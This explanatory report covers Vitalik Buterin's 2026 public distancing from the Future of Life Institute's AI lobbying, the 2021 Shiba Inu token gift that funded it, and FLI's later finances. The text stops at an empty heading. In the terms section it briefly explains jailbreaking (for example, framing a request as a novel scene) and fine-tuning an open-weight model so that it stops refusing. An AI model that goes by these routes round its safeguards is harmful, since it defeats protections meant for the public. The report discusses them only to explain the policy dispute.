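# Vitalik Buterin's Break with the Future of Life Institute over AI Politics

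## Who Buterin and the Future of Life Institute are, and what they disagree about

On 13 March 2026 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, wrote on X that his past giving to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not mean he backs its political work on artificial intelligence (AI). FLI is a US charity that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, above all from advanced AI. Buterin is by far its largest donor, because in 2021 he gave it a huge holding of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a joke cryptocurrency. He warned that large, well-funded political campaigns can backfire and produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile". Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president, replied by stressing what Buterin and FLI still have in common. Malwa (2026) reported the same day, in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*, that Buterin had raised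 his concerns with FLI several times before he went public.

### Vitalik Buterin

Buterin, a Russian-born Canadian, set out the design of Ethereum in 2013, at nineteen. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain jointly with no company in charge, and anyone can run programs on it that hold and move money. Most of his wealth comes from its currency, ether. He still spends much of his time on security, and *Ethereum's Co-Founder Takes On Crypto's Next Security Threat. Who Is Vitalik Buterin?* (Rivas, November 2026) profiled him in connection with a warning about cryptocurrency wallets. That background probably influences his view of AI. Someone who designs systems that guard other people's money has to assume that attackers will try every way round a protection, and he seems to hold AI protections to the same standard.

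His concern about AI also goes back years. In May 2021, when he gave away much of his SHIB, he also sent ether to GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar, and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on the danger of AI that humans can't control. The forum post *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate* lists both gifts.

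Two and a half years later Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, answered a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted technology to advance faster and with fewer doubts. Buterin illustrated three attitudes to technology. Opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, accelerationists such as Andreessen see danger behind and utopia ahead, and Buterin sees danger behind and several roads ahead, some good and some bad. The direction of technology therefore matters as well as its speed, and he argued that people have to choose it deliberately because the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the good roads. He thanked Nate Soares of MIRI and Jaan Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board, among others, for comments on the essay. He therefore already had ties to people worried about AI before his criticism of March 2026.

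### The Future of Life Institute

Five people founded FLI in 2014, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype. In January 2015 they brought economists, lawyers, ethicists, and AI researchers from universities and companies to a conference in Puerto Rico. Later that month, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced the gift that made FLI a funder of research. FLI then invited proposals from researchers, according to Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that has itself given to FLI. The first round paid out $7 million for work on AI safety (*Timeline of Future of Life Institute*).

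FLI now takes no money from Big Tech or from any company trying to build human-level AI. The policy, in FLI's *Finances*, names Musk's SpaceXAI as one of the companies whose money it would refuse. FLI also takes no government money.

The five founders still make up the board, but their titles have changed and some sources give the old ones. FLI's *Our people* now lists Aguirre as President and CEO and Tegmark as Founder and Chair. SCAI's *Max TEGMARK* (2025), from the organisers of a Singapore conference on AI, still listed Tegmark as FLI's president in April 2025, and FLI's *Anthony Aguirre* still describes Aguirre as executive director and secretary of the board. Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Aguirre holds a chair in physics at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and co-created Metaculus, a website where people forecast events in science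 and technology.

FLI is a charity with offices in California, Washington, Brussels and London. Of the 38 people on its staff list, 20 work on policy, including specialists in US state governments, the United Nations and military AI, and one person whose job is to win over trade unions. FLI says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that its mission is to steer transformative technology, particularly AI, towards outcomes that are good for people. It wants governments to hold AI companies to safety standards, as they do airlines and drug makers, and it condemns the race to build AI more capable than any human. It also campaigns on harms it already sees, including psychological damage to children and job losses.

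Buterin's gift to FLI was unconditional, so the institute may spend it on any part of its mission. The policy staff and the board decide FLI's positions, and the institute says Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Tallinn is the only donor who has a role, with one of the board's five votes. Because Buterin had attached no conditions that he might have raised with FLI's lawyers in 2026, he could only argue, first in private and then in public.

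### A short timeline

- **May 2014.** The founders launch FLI at an event at MIT, which FLI's *Our history* gives as the start of the organisation.
- **2021.** Buterin gives FLI about half of the SHIB he has left after selling what he can. The other half goes to a fund for Covid relief in India. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*, date that transfer to 12 May.
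- **March 2023.** FLI publishes an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asks every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands sign it, Musk among them. No leading laboratory stops.
- **March 2026.** FLI signs *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, alongside teachers' and actors' unions, Christian organisations and the Progressive Democrats of America. On the 13th Buterin publishes his post, in which he praises the declaration and distances himself from FLI's wider campaigning.
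- **28 November 2026.** Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, takes issue with the essayist Scott Alexander. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people who think their AI company reckless should resign and tell the press and governments why. Alexander is against it, and Buterin disputes the alternative that Alexander wants to keep open.

### The AI terms in the dispute

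An *existential risk* is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently cripple humanity. FLI works on three sources of it: AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. The worry about AI centres on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person can. Open Philanthropy sets the threshold at systems that match people "at a wide range of cognitive tasks", and expects any harm to come from deliberate misuse or catastrophic accidents. *Superintelligence* is the stage beyond AGI, at which AI outdoes the best human experts in nearly every field.

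A company trains an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's output is good enough. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers, customers use the model over the internet, and the company can monitor what they ask and close their accounts. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the company has published. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it, and the company cannot take it back. Buterin and the press often call these models "open-source AI", although open source in the strict sense would also require releasing enough of the training code and data for others to study and rebuild the model.

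*Safeguards* are measures that developers build into a model or a laboratory device to make it refuse dangerous requests. A chatbot's developer may train it to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and may add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. A manufacturer of DNA synthesisers, which build genetic material to order, can program them to check each order against a list of dangerous sequences.

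Two of the ways to get around a model's safeguards come up often in this dispute. *Jailbreaking* means wording a request so that the model answers despite its training, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. This doesn't change the model, so the developer of a closed model can study the trick and try to block it. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. Companies do this for ordinary reasons, such as adapting a model to legal drafting, but it can also train a model to stop refusing requests. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can fine-tune it at home without permission.

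### What a US charity may do in politics

US law treats some kinds of political activity quite differently from others. FLI is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a charity exempt from income tax under that section of the tax code. It may argue in public about an issue as much as it likes, including by publishing reports, holding conferences and buying advertisements about the dangers of AI.

Charities may lobby, which means trying to influence particular legislation, within limits. Under a 1934 rule, lobbying may form "no substantial part" of a charity's activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity*. That phrase is vague, so a charity that wants certainty can choose a fixed spending test instead, which allows at most $1 million of lobbying a year, however large its budget.

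No 501(c)(3) organisation may support or oppose a candidate for public office, directly or indirectly, whether with money or with a statement. Senator Lyndon Johnson introduced the ban on the Senate floor in 1954, apparently with almost no debate. A charity that breaks it can lose its tax exemption and may owe special taxes. The IRS does allow charities to hold candidate forums, publish voter guides and register voters, provided they favour no candidate, according to its *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*.

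Other groups have more freedom. A 501(c)(4), the tax code's category for "social welfare" organisations, may lobby without limit and take some part in elections, so long as that is not its main activity. A *super PAC* may raise and spend unlimited sums to help or defeat candidates for federal office, but it may not give money to their campaigns, as USAFacts' *Super PAC definition* explains. It also may not coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court struck down the cap on donations to groups that spend independently of candidates. They must report their donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that if a donor is itself an organisation, the public may never learn who first supplied the money.

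Suppose a senator is blocking an AI safety bill. FLI may run unlimited ads about the danger of AI, and it may urge voters to call the senator about the bill if it stays within the limits on lobbying. It may not tell them to vote the senator out, though a super PAC may. Buterin is worried about how large the campaigns are and where they lead, so a campaign could trouble him even if it stayed well within charity law.

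### Where they part

Buterin and FLI largely agree about the danger. Buterin wants people to choose the direction of technology, FLI describes its purpose as steering it, and neither trusts the market to set that direction. Buterin does not think the alarm is premature. He cites AI's progress from chatbots in 2024 to a 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, as a sign of the pace.

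They disagree about how to use money and influence in the time that is left. According to Buterin's post, FLI reasons that AGI is coming fast and the big AI companies spend heavily on lobbying, so somebody has to lobby against them. Buterin expects this to go wrong. In Malwa's account of his argument, campaigners first ask for safeguards, but users of open-weight models can remove them, so the campaigners move on to banning such models and then to backing one trustworthy company against all the rest. He also expects governments to exempt their own security agencies from the rules, although those agencies can be a source of the danger. He would rather the money went to technology that makes attacks of every kind easier to withstand, a programme he calls d/acc.

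The disagreement depends largely on how much time is left before AI becomes dangerous. In his November essay, Buterin describes two camps. One expects AI to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, so its members ask how everyone can get a share. The other thinks superintelligence able to destroy the world may be less than three years away, and wonders why anyone is still building it. FLI's turn to politics makes most sense to the second camp, since new defences take years to spread and a law can bind a handful of companies at once. But a short deadline also makes it more tempting to let one well-meaning company get ahead of the others, which is the outcome Buterin fears. He says he has only "medium confidence" in his own views and thinks anyone with more is "totally crazy".

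The November essay is about that temptation. It criticizes Plan C, a strategy Alexander discusses, in which safety-minded AI companies widen their lead, then pause and use the time to make their AI safe. Buterin considers this functionally the same as openly nationalist calls for America to win the AI race, since in both cases people who believe they are the good side hurry to build the dangerous thing first. FLI campaigns against the race to superintelligence, has no part in Plan C, and signed a declaration that Buterin admires. His March warning therefore applies to FLI only if a campaign for safeguards will slide towards bans and one company's dominance even when the people who run it want neither.

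## What Buterin wrote and how Aguirre replied

In his post of 13 March, Buterin complained that users of X often brought up his large gift to FLI, "connecting me to various policy actions that they take". He wanted to "make clear the record" on his tie to the institute, and on where the two sides agree and differ. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reproduced the opening of his post and concluded that donating to a charity doesn't mean endorsing everything it does or having a say in its decisions. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* led with much the same point. Both outlets paraphrased him fairly, and FLI itself says that he has no role in its decisions.

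### The roadmap and the turn to politics

Buterin says that in 2021 FLI showed him "a comprehensive roadmap" covering all the major existential risks (biology, nuclear weapons and AI). It also included work for peace and "pro-epistemics" initiatives, which he explains as helping people know the truth "in adversarial contexts", where somebody may be trying to mislead them. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?* quoted the passage.

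*Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026) and a TodayOnChain summary of a story by The Block, a crypto news site, both describe this as a "technical roadmap". The phrase doesn't fit Buterin's own description very well, because that description includes work for peace, which isn't really engineering. He can't have thought he was paying only for technical work.

Buterin had not made any part of the roadmap a condition of his gift, so FLI was free to change course. He had expected FLI to get $10–25 million for the tokens, but it got about $500 million, at least twenty times as much. The amount matters to his argument because he objects to large-scale political action.

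Buterin wrote that at some point after the gift, FLI went through "an internal pivot" and took up "cultural and political action as a primary method". The word "primary" is consistent with FLI having done some political work before the pivot and other work after it. Malwa, who quoted the sentence, went further and wrote that FLI would "soon pivot its entire strategy". "Soon" and "entire" are Malwa's words, and the passages quoted in the press give no date for the pivot.

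FLI's reason, according to Buterin, was that AGI was approaching and the big AI companies had lobbying power. CryptoPotato reports that FLI told him things had changed since 2021. This is a critic's summary of FLI's case, though nobody at FLI seems to have objected to it.

MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026), a news report that the crypto exchange reposted, describes Buterin as "acknowledging their concerns". But he left half of the case unanswered, at least in the passages the press quoted. If FLI stays out of politics, companies that spend heavily to stop regulation face less opposition, and Buterin did not propose another way to counter them. He wrote instead about the harm that FLI's own spending might do.

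### "Big money pools"

Buterin's main worry in the post is that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" "can easily" have unintended results and set off a backlash. He added that the solutions it produces may also turn out "both authoritarian and fragile", even when nobody meant them to. He stops short of predicting these outcomes, and he grants in the last remark that FLI means well.

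"Authoritarian and fragile" describes Buterin's fear that people will give up freedom under a security rule without getting the safety they expect in return. The rule would give officials or a company power over everyone who obeys it, while anyone determined to do harm would find a way around it.

### The biosafety example

He illustrated this with FLI's work on biosafety. The institute's "primary approach", he wrote, has been to ask how to put guards into AI models and into the devices that make genetic material, "so that they refuse to create bad stuff". He called that "a very fragile solution", because people can jailbreak a model, fine-tune it or otherwise evade the restriction. He wrote that relying entirely on this strategy can lead to "very dark places", such as a call to ban open-source AI and then, he expects, support for "one good-guy AI company" that would dominate the world and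 keep everybody else from reaching its level. He returned to the danger of relying on one company in his November essay, as EconoTimes reported in *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*.

The quoted passage doesn't explain how one step leads to the next, but the reasoning is probably something like this. Anyone can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model, so a campaigner who relies on safeguards will come to see published weights as the main problem. If a law then bans publishing weights, the most powerful models stay with a few companies, and the campaigner starts to ask which company is the most careful and how to keep it ahead.

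Buterin's warning applies only to people who bet everything on guards. He did not write that FLI had called for a ban on open models or chosen a favourite company. Malwa dropped the condition by describing these outcomes as the "logical endpoint" of FLI's approach. CryptoPotato wrote of governments backing one "approved" company, but the quoted word isn't in Buterin's passage. Buterin used "good-guy" to mock people who think they know who the good guys are, and the term has little to do with official approval.

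The example fits awkwardly in a complaint about politics, because designing a DNA synthesiser to block the production of a virus is engineering. The connection is presumably that such guards do little good unless a law requires every manufacturer to install them. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026), a repost from the crypto site Blockonomi, makes the connection explicit by referring to "biosafety restrictions tied to political enforcement". That is the reporter's phrase, and Buterin may not have been thinking mainly of enforcement.

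He ended the passage by warning that approaches like this "VERY EASILY backfire" because "they make the rest of the world your enemy". The MEXC report on his explanation of the gift puts this more mildly: AI safety could lose credibility around the world if people associated it with particular companies or countries trying to dominate the technology. Another repost, Blockonomi's *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws Support From Future of Life Institute*, adds that cooperation on new technology depends on worldwide trust. This concern applies mainly to the last step of his sequence, because a government in Asia has little reason to accept an American company's dominance merely because American campaigners consider that company responsible.

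### Exemptions for the state

Buterin separately objected to exempting national security agencies. He cited leaks from government laboratory programmes as evidence that such agencies can themselves be a source of the danger. Unlike jailbreaks, which let people get round a rule meant to cover them, an exemption leaves some of the most capable actors outside the rule from the start.

The accounts differ on how strongly he put it. Malwa paraphrases him as saying that governments "inevitably" grant such exemptions, while MEXC writes "often". The difference matters because campaigners can lobby against an exemption that is merely common, but if every regulation has one, the objection counts against this kind of regulation altogether. Neither account names a particular leak, so readers have no example to help them judge how much of the danger comes from the state.

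### What he prefers, and what he praised

Buterin would rather build defences than depend on AI models to refuse harmful requests. His d/acc programme covers air filtration, early detection of pandemics, and secure hardware that attackers cannot easily subvert, such as chips and devices. In principle these defences answer both of his objections, because a good air filter removes a virus from a room whether it came from a terrorist who had jailbroken a chatbot or from a military laboratory that no regulation covered.

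Buterin wants developers to publish their designs for such technology, so that everyone can benefit and no single actor controls it. According to MEXC, he had recently allocated about $40 million to these goals. That is less than a tenth of what FLI raised from his tokens. Much of the money was for secure hardware, which he expects to help Ethereum's users and cybersecurity in general.

The rest of the post is friendly. Buterin was "heartened" by some of FLI's recent work, above all the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which he said "unites conservatives, progressives and libertarians, America, Europe and China". According to Bitcoinist, he called it a "very good philosophical path forward". He also welcomed FLI's research into how to keep AI from concentrating power. He closed by wishing the institute well and urging it to be careful.

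This praise makes his position more complicated than most headlines suggested. The Declaration is a political text. The Future of Life Institute lists it on its home page under communications, next to Protect What's Human, a campaign that was new as of the institute's 1 March newsletter, less than two weeks before Buterin's post. Buterin evidently doesn't object to every attempt to move public opinion, but he seems to judge them partly by who could join. Conservatives and progressives, or Americans and Chinese, can sign the same call to keep humans in charge of AI, but few people outside a country would sign a call for that country's company to win.

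### Aguirre's reply

CoinDesk had no reply from FLI when it published Malwa's story. Cointelegraph, another crypto news site, also had none in the first version of its story, which MEXC copied. On 16 March Cointelegraph added a response from Aguirre.

Aguirre expressed respect for Buterin and spoke of a "pro-human future" that they both want. He named coordination, epistemics, compute governance, secure chips and formal verification as work that FLI supports. *Compute governance* means tracking or controlling the specialised chips that companies need to train advanced AI. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program or chip meets its specification.

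By choosing this list, Aguirre was in effect telling Buterin that FLI still cares about the things that won him over. Epistemics was part of the roadmap Buterin remembers from 2021, and secure chips and formal verification are close to the secure hardware he now funds.

The shared vocabulary may hide a disagreement, however. A "secure chip" can mean one that protects its owner from intruders or one that prevents its owner from using it in forbidden ways. CryptoPotato connects Buterin's $40 million with privacy and cybersecurity, which suggests that he mainly wants to protect owners. Compute governance, by contrast, requires somebody, probably a government, to know who holds the chips and perhaps be able to limit what they do with them. Buterin had just warned that governments exempt their own agencies from such rules.

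The table sets his main points beside the reply that Cointelegraph reported.

| Buterin's point | Aguirre's reply |
|---|---|
| FLI made cultural and political action a primary method | No denial and no defence |
| Large, well-funded campaigns can backfire | General support for coordination, with nothing on the size or funding of campaigns |
| Guards in models and devices are fragile, and relying on them can lead to bans and one dominant company | No answer |
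| Governments exempt their own security organisations | No answer |
| Defensive technology is the better course | Partial agreement, on secure chips and formal verification |
| The Pro-Human AI Declaration shows a good way forward | Agreement on a "pro-human future" |

Aguirre did not dispute the charge that FLI had turned political. That would have been hard, because more than half of FLI's listed staff worked on policy and a new campaign had just begun. More surprisingly, he didn't defend the turn, even though Buterin had already set out the argument that time is short and the companies are lobbying. He may have seen no advantage in a public quarrel with FLI's largest donor, or thought a news story was the wrong place to argue about jailbreaks. He also didn't address the biosafety example, but that doesn't mean he accepted it.

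This appears to be FLI's only public answer. Tegmark, the institute's chair, does not seem to have replied separately. FLI could have continued the argument in its 1 April newsletter, titled "What does it mean to be “pro-human”?". The advertised topics included a proposed moratorium on data centres and military AI, but not Buterin. The list ends with "and more", so his absence from it is weak evidence that FLI did not respond further.

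### Where the press went beyond the post

Some outlets reported Buterin's clarification as a break with FLI. TodayOnChain's *Shiba Inu's shib created a $1 billion AI policy war chest*, which credits CoinDesk, ends its headline with "and Vitalik regrets it". The word "regret" does not appear in the quoted passages of the post or in the body of Malwa's article. The closest wording in the article is Malwa's summary that FLI is using the money in ways that make Buterin "uncomfortable", which does not necessarily mean that he regrets giving it.

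ForexGame's *Ethereum Founder Cuts Ties with AI Group He Funded with Meme Coins* (2026) reported a break that Buterin did not declare. He had no obvious ties left to cut, since he had made the gift five years earlier and had no role at FLI. Blockonomi's "Withdraws Support" has the same fault, since he could not take back an unconditional gift, gave no sign of wanting to, and praised some of the work FLI was doing at the time.

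The claim that he is "no longer aligned" with FLI is closer to the truth, but the words are probably not his. CryptoRank's *Buterin says he’s no longer aligned with group funded by SHIB gift* attributes them to him without quotation marks, and so does *Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying*. The softer form, "no longer closely aligned", seems to be a reporter's paraphrase too. It reasonably describes his view of FLI's methods but is less accurate about aims, given his warmth towards the Declaration and FLI's research on concentrated power.

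Bitcoinist asked in its headline whether the gift itself had backfired, but Buterin had used that word about strategies that might go wrong in the future. PANews' headline, *Vitalik clarified his relationship with the AI security organization FLI* (2026), describes his purpose much more accurately.

The coverage also misreported the donation. Buterin hadn't asked for the tokens, but he chose to give half of what remained to FLI after it showed him its roadmap, so Malwa was wrong to call it "a donation Buterin never planned". He gave FLI unsold tokens and left the selling to the institute, though TodayOnChain's summary says he sold his holdings first. FLI received about half of the "$1 billion AI policy war chest" in the headlines. The billion was the book value of the tokens in Buterin's wallet at their peak, or roughly what FLI and the Indian Covid fund later raised between them, and the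 Covid fund's half was never meant for AI policy.

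## How a gift of Shiba Inu tokens came to fund the institute

FLI began 2021 with $2.4 million and ended it with $537 million. Almost all of the difference came from the Shiba Inu tokens Buterin gave it in May. He acted in a hurry, attached no conditions, and badly underestimated how much the tokens would sell for.

### The unsolicited tokens

An anonymous developer known as Ryoshi launched SHIB in August 2020 and sent half the tokens to Buterin's public wallet. Anyone can send tokens to a blockchain address, and its owner can't refuse them. In a joke white paper called a "woofpaper", which McGregor and colleagues quoted, Ryoshi wrote that the coin would grow and survive as long as Buterin did not sell. The gift was good marketing because it attached a famous name to the coin. It also took half the supply off the market. With fewer tokens for sale, buyers could push the price up quickly,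 and by the spring of 2021 Buterin's holding was worth billions of dollars on paper.

Buterin wanted to sell before the bubble burst, but he could not easily get at the tokens. They were in a cold wallet, whose key is kept off any computer connected to the internet. The key is a very long number, and anyone who knows it can move everything in the wallet. Buterin had split his into two numbers that he had to add together, so a thief who found only one could not use it. According to Malwa, his stepmother in Canada went into his closet and read him one 78-digit number over the phone, and he had the other on a piece of paper in his backpack. But according to Stockhead's *Buterin recounts ‘insanely crazy’ Shiba Inu story*, both pieces of paper were at the family home in Canada while Buterin was stuck in Singapore under Covid restrictions. He bought a new laptop to access the wallet.

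The same wallet held 325,000 ether, worth about A$1.2 billion. Once Buterin had put the key together, he thought it unsafe to leave anything in the wallet, so he also had to move the ether to a new one, which he feared might contain a bug. He was risking a large part of his fortune to give away tokens he had never wanted, which may help explain why he did not stop to negotiate terms with the charities.

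Buterin sold what SHIB he could for ether and gave about $50 million to GiveWell. In Malwa's account, he then gave half of the remaining tokens to CryptoRelief, the Indian Covid fund, and half to FLI. Cryptonewz (2021) reported that Buterin burned 90% of his SHIB, a large step that Malwa leaves out, and gave most of the rest to charities. Burning tokens means sending them to an address that nobody has the key to, which effectively destroys them.

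The accounts are consistent if Buterin burned the tokens after donating to the Indian charity CryptoRelief. Ryoshi had issued one quadrillion SHIB, so Buterin's half was about 500 trillion. He sent 50 trillion to CryptoRelief, which left about 450 trillion, and burning 90% of those would have left about 45 trillion for FLI. The two charities would then have received nearly equal amounts, as Buterin remembers, each about a tenth of what Ryoshi had sent him.

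Burning the tokens probably helped both charities. While Buterin held hundreds of trillions of SHIB, potential buyers had to worry that he would sell. After he destroyed them, only the charities were left to sell large amounts from his original holding.

### Five figures for one gift

Press reports and official filings give several values for the gift, and most of them are correct for what they measure.

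| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | The SHIB and other joke coins Buterin sent to CryptoRelief, at market prices on 12 May 2021 |
| About $1 billion | The money that CryptoRelief and FLI raised, added together |
| $665.8 million | FLI's tokens at their market price when it received them |
| About $542 million | The same tokens, less the loss FLI recorded on selling assets in 2021 |
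| Roughly $500 million | What Buterin says FLI raised |

FLI's spokesman, Ben Cumming, gave the figure of $665.8 million. Bordelon (2024) found the gift's size in a filing to the European Union's transparency register, where FLI valued the tokens at €603 million, and first reported it to a wide audience in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*. The amount is a book value, because US accounting rules require a charity to record a gift at its fair value on the day it arrives, even if the charity could not sell it for that much.

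The value FLI recorded looks lower than that of CryptoRelief's equal share mainly because SHIB's price dropped. According to McGregor and colleagues, news of the Indian gift cut the price by 33% and reduced the coin's total market value to $7.6 billion. They also put CryptoRelief's 50 trillion tokens at 10% of those available. At the lower price, 45 trillion tokens would have been worth about $680 million, very close to what FLI recorded.

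FLI then sold the tokens for less than their recorded value. Its 2021 tax return, as reproduced by Intellispect, shows $665.9 million in noncash gifts and a $123.6 million loss on the sale of assets. The difference is about $542 million, or 81 cents per dollar of recorded value. This loss probably explains the gap between FLI's figure and Buterin's "roughly $500 million", which is a reasonable rounding of $542 million.

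The subtraction is approximate. Some of the loss may have come from other assets, such as ether that FLI received in exchange for SHIB and later sold. FLI also ended the year with $123.9 million in "other assets", which the return does not break down. If those were unsold tokens, FLI had raised closer to $420 million in cash by December 2021 and sold the rest later.

CryptoRelief's half of the supposed "$1 billion AI policy war chest" went partly to medical infrastructure in India and partly to Balvi, Buterin's own research initiative.

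### Why Buterin expected $10–25 million

Buterin's estimate was low because SHIB had thin liquidity, meaning little money was available to buy it. A market price applies only to the next small sale. Someone who sells a tenth of all available tokens runs out of buyers willing to pay that price and has to accept less and less from the others.

Many cryptocurrency exchanges use a *pool* instead of individual buyers. A pool is a program that holds a stock of tokens and a stock of money and trades one for the other by a fixed rule. If a pool holds X tokens and Y dollars, its price per token is Y/X. The usual rule keeps X × Y the same after every trade, so when somebody sells tokens to the pool, the dollars in it shrink in inverse proportion to the tokens.

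Let a seller bring tokens worth S dollars at the current price. At a price of Y/X, that is SX/Y tokens. The pool now holds X + SX/Y tokens, or X(Y + S)/Y. To keep the product unchanged, it must be left with Y²/(Y + S) dollars, and the seller receives the difference:

Proceeds = Y − Y²/(Y + S) = Y × S/(Y + S)

A small sale brings nearly its full value, because S adds little to the denominator. A huge sale brings almost Y, all the dollars in the pool, but never more. If Y is $25 million and S is $665 million, the seller gets about $24 million, less than 4% of the book value, and the token's price drops by 99.9%. The $25 million is only an illustration, since the size of SHIB's pools in May 2021 would have changed from hour to hour. But it shows how someone could reasonably expect $10–25 million from tokens worth hundreds of millions on paper. In this model, that estimate amounts to a guess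 that the pools held about that much in dollars.

Selling in smaller batches brings in more money only if other people buy SHIB between the sales, which puts dollars back in the pool and raises the price again. Without those purchases, twenty small sales to the same pool bring in exactly as much as one large sale, because each starts at the low price the last one left.

| How the seller disposes of $665 million in tokens | Proceeds |
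|---|---|
| One sale | About $24 million |
| 20 equal sales, with nobody buying in between | About $24 million |
| 20 equal sales, with the pool and price restored each time | About $285 million |
| 81 equal sales, with the pool and price restored each time | About $500 million |

FLI would have needed a pool of about $2 billion to raise $500 million in a single sale. With a steady flow of new buyers, it could have raised the same amount from a $25 million pool in 81 sales, or fewer than two a week over a year. Buterin's estimate was probably wrong mainly because he expected too few new buyers. He seems to have thought SHIB was a bubble about to burst, which would have left no one to replenish the pool.

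The model ignores fees and includes only one pool, whereas SHIB traded on several exchanges, including large ones that match buyers with sellers directly and may have had much more money on offer. It also leaves out private deals, in which a trading firm buys a large block at an agreed discount and takes on the risk of reselling it. Other omissions make the model too optimistic. CryptoRelief had a similar number of tokens to sell at the same time, and other holders who knew that two charities were selling had a reason to sell first. It is also optimistic to assume that the price recovers completely after every sale in any market, especially one for memecoins.

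FLI's tax return records the loss on its sales but not the method, and neither FLI nor Buterin seems to have published an account of who bought the tokens, or when. The nearest available guide to how FLI may have sold them is the advice that CryptoRelief received. Kris Marszalek, who runs the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the fund should sell "slowly and prudently" because the market could not absorb 50 trillion tokens. Ketan Surana of Coinsbit India, another exchange, suggested selling some or all of the tokens on Indian or foreign exchanges, or paying suppliers of medical goods directly in tokens. The fund itself expected to raise "a sizeable chunk" of the $1.2 billion. That forecast was more accurate than Buterin's, since he says that the fund, like FLI, raised about $500 million.

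FLI's discount of about 19% makes a sudden sale to small pools very unlikely, because that would have lost nearly all the tokens' value. Gradual sales, private deals or both would fit. The market also held up better than Buterin had feared. Cryptonewz reported that by October 2021 SHIB had recovered from its plunge to become the thirteenth-largest cryptocurrency. A seller spreading sales over months would therefore have found plenty of buyers.

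Buterin's expectations when he chose FLI matter for his later complaint. He believed he was giving a small charity perhaps ten times what it already had, enough to pay for a few years of research and some staff. He did not know he was creating one of the largest pools of money in AI safety, and he may well have asked for different terms if he had.

### Where the money went in 2021 and 2022

FLI took in $482,479 in 2020 and paid no salaries. With the gift, it took in $670.5 million in 2021. These figures come from its Form 990s, the public tax returns that US charities must file every year, which ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer* collects.

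FLI gave away little of this at first. Its grants to US organisations in 2021 totalled $13.4 million, including $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF), a large charity that manages *donor-advised funds*. SVCF legally owns the money in such a fund, but the donor can still recommend which charities should receive it. FLI described the payment only as support for charitable work in line with its own mission.

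The gift also paid for a $25 million grants programme that FLI announced in 2021. Part of it went to fellowships in AI safety that carry Buterin's name. FLI's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) introduced the first class of "Vitalik Buterin Fellows", eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher. These fellowships are close to what Buterin had thought he was supporting, but they also keep his name on FLI's work long after he lost any say in it, which gives people on X some basis for connecting him with FLI's policies.

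FLI then moved most of the money out of its own accounts. According to its *2023 financial statement*, FLI started 2022 with $537.1 million, made $372.7 million in grants, lost $150.8 million on its investments, and ended the year with $11.6 million.

The investment loss was more than a quarter of what FLI had held in January. Together with the loss on asset sales in 2021, it comes to $274 million, or about 41% of the gift's original book value of $665.8 million. Nobody spent that $274 million, so an account of what FLI did with the gift should exclude it.

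Two of the 2022 grants set up new organisations. FLI gave $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation, a grant-maker with no connection to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong. It gave $25.0 million to the Future of Life Foundation, which, according to Bordelon, planned to start three to five new organisations a year to steer AI and other technologies in a good direction.

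Both grants date from 2022, although Kindora, a website that helps charities find funders, lists them under 2025. Lightcone's return for 2022, its first, shows $162,587,667 from a related organisation, exactly the amount of its grant. Cause IQ, a database of charities, also lists the Future of Life Foundation's $25,025,000 under 2022. Kindora's error could mislead readers, because a transfer of $162.6 million in 2025 would look like a sudden expansion just before Buterin's post.

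The two grants add up to $187.6 million, about half of the total for the year. The smaller grants that Kindora lists add only a few million more, so roughly $180 million went to recipients it doesn't list. Cumming partly explained this in 2024, when he told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and to other nonprofits that mainly manage assets. He called this a "routine setup" for a charity with large resources. Lightcone is evidently one of those nonprofits, and most of the unlisted $180 million most likely went to a donor-advised fund.

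That would make the money hard to trace further. A foundation has to publish its own assets and grants, but a charity that manages donor-advised funds reports them all together, so an outsider cannot look up how much remains in a particular fund or which grants it has made.

### The Lightcone Foundation

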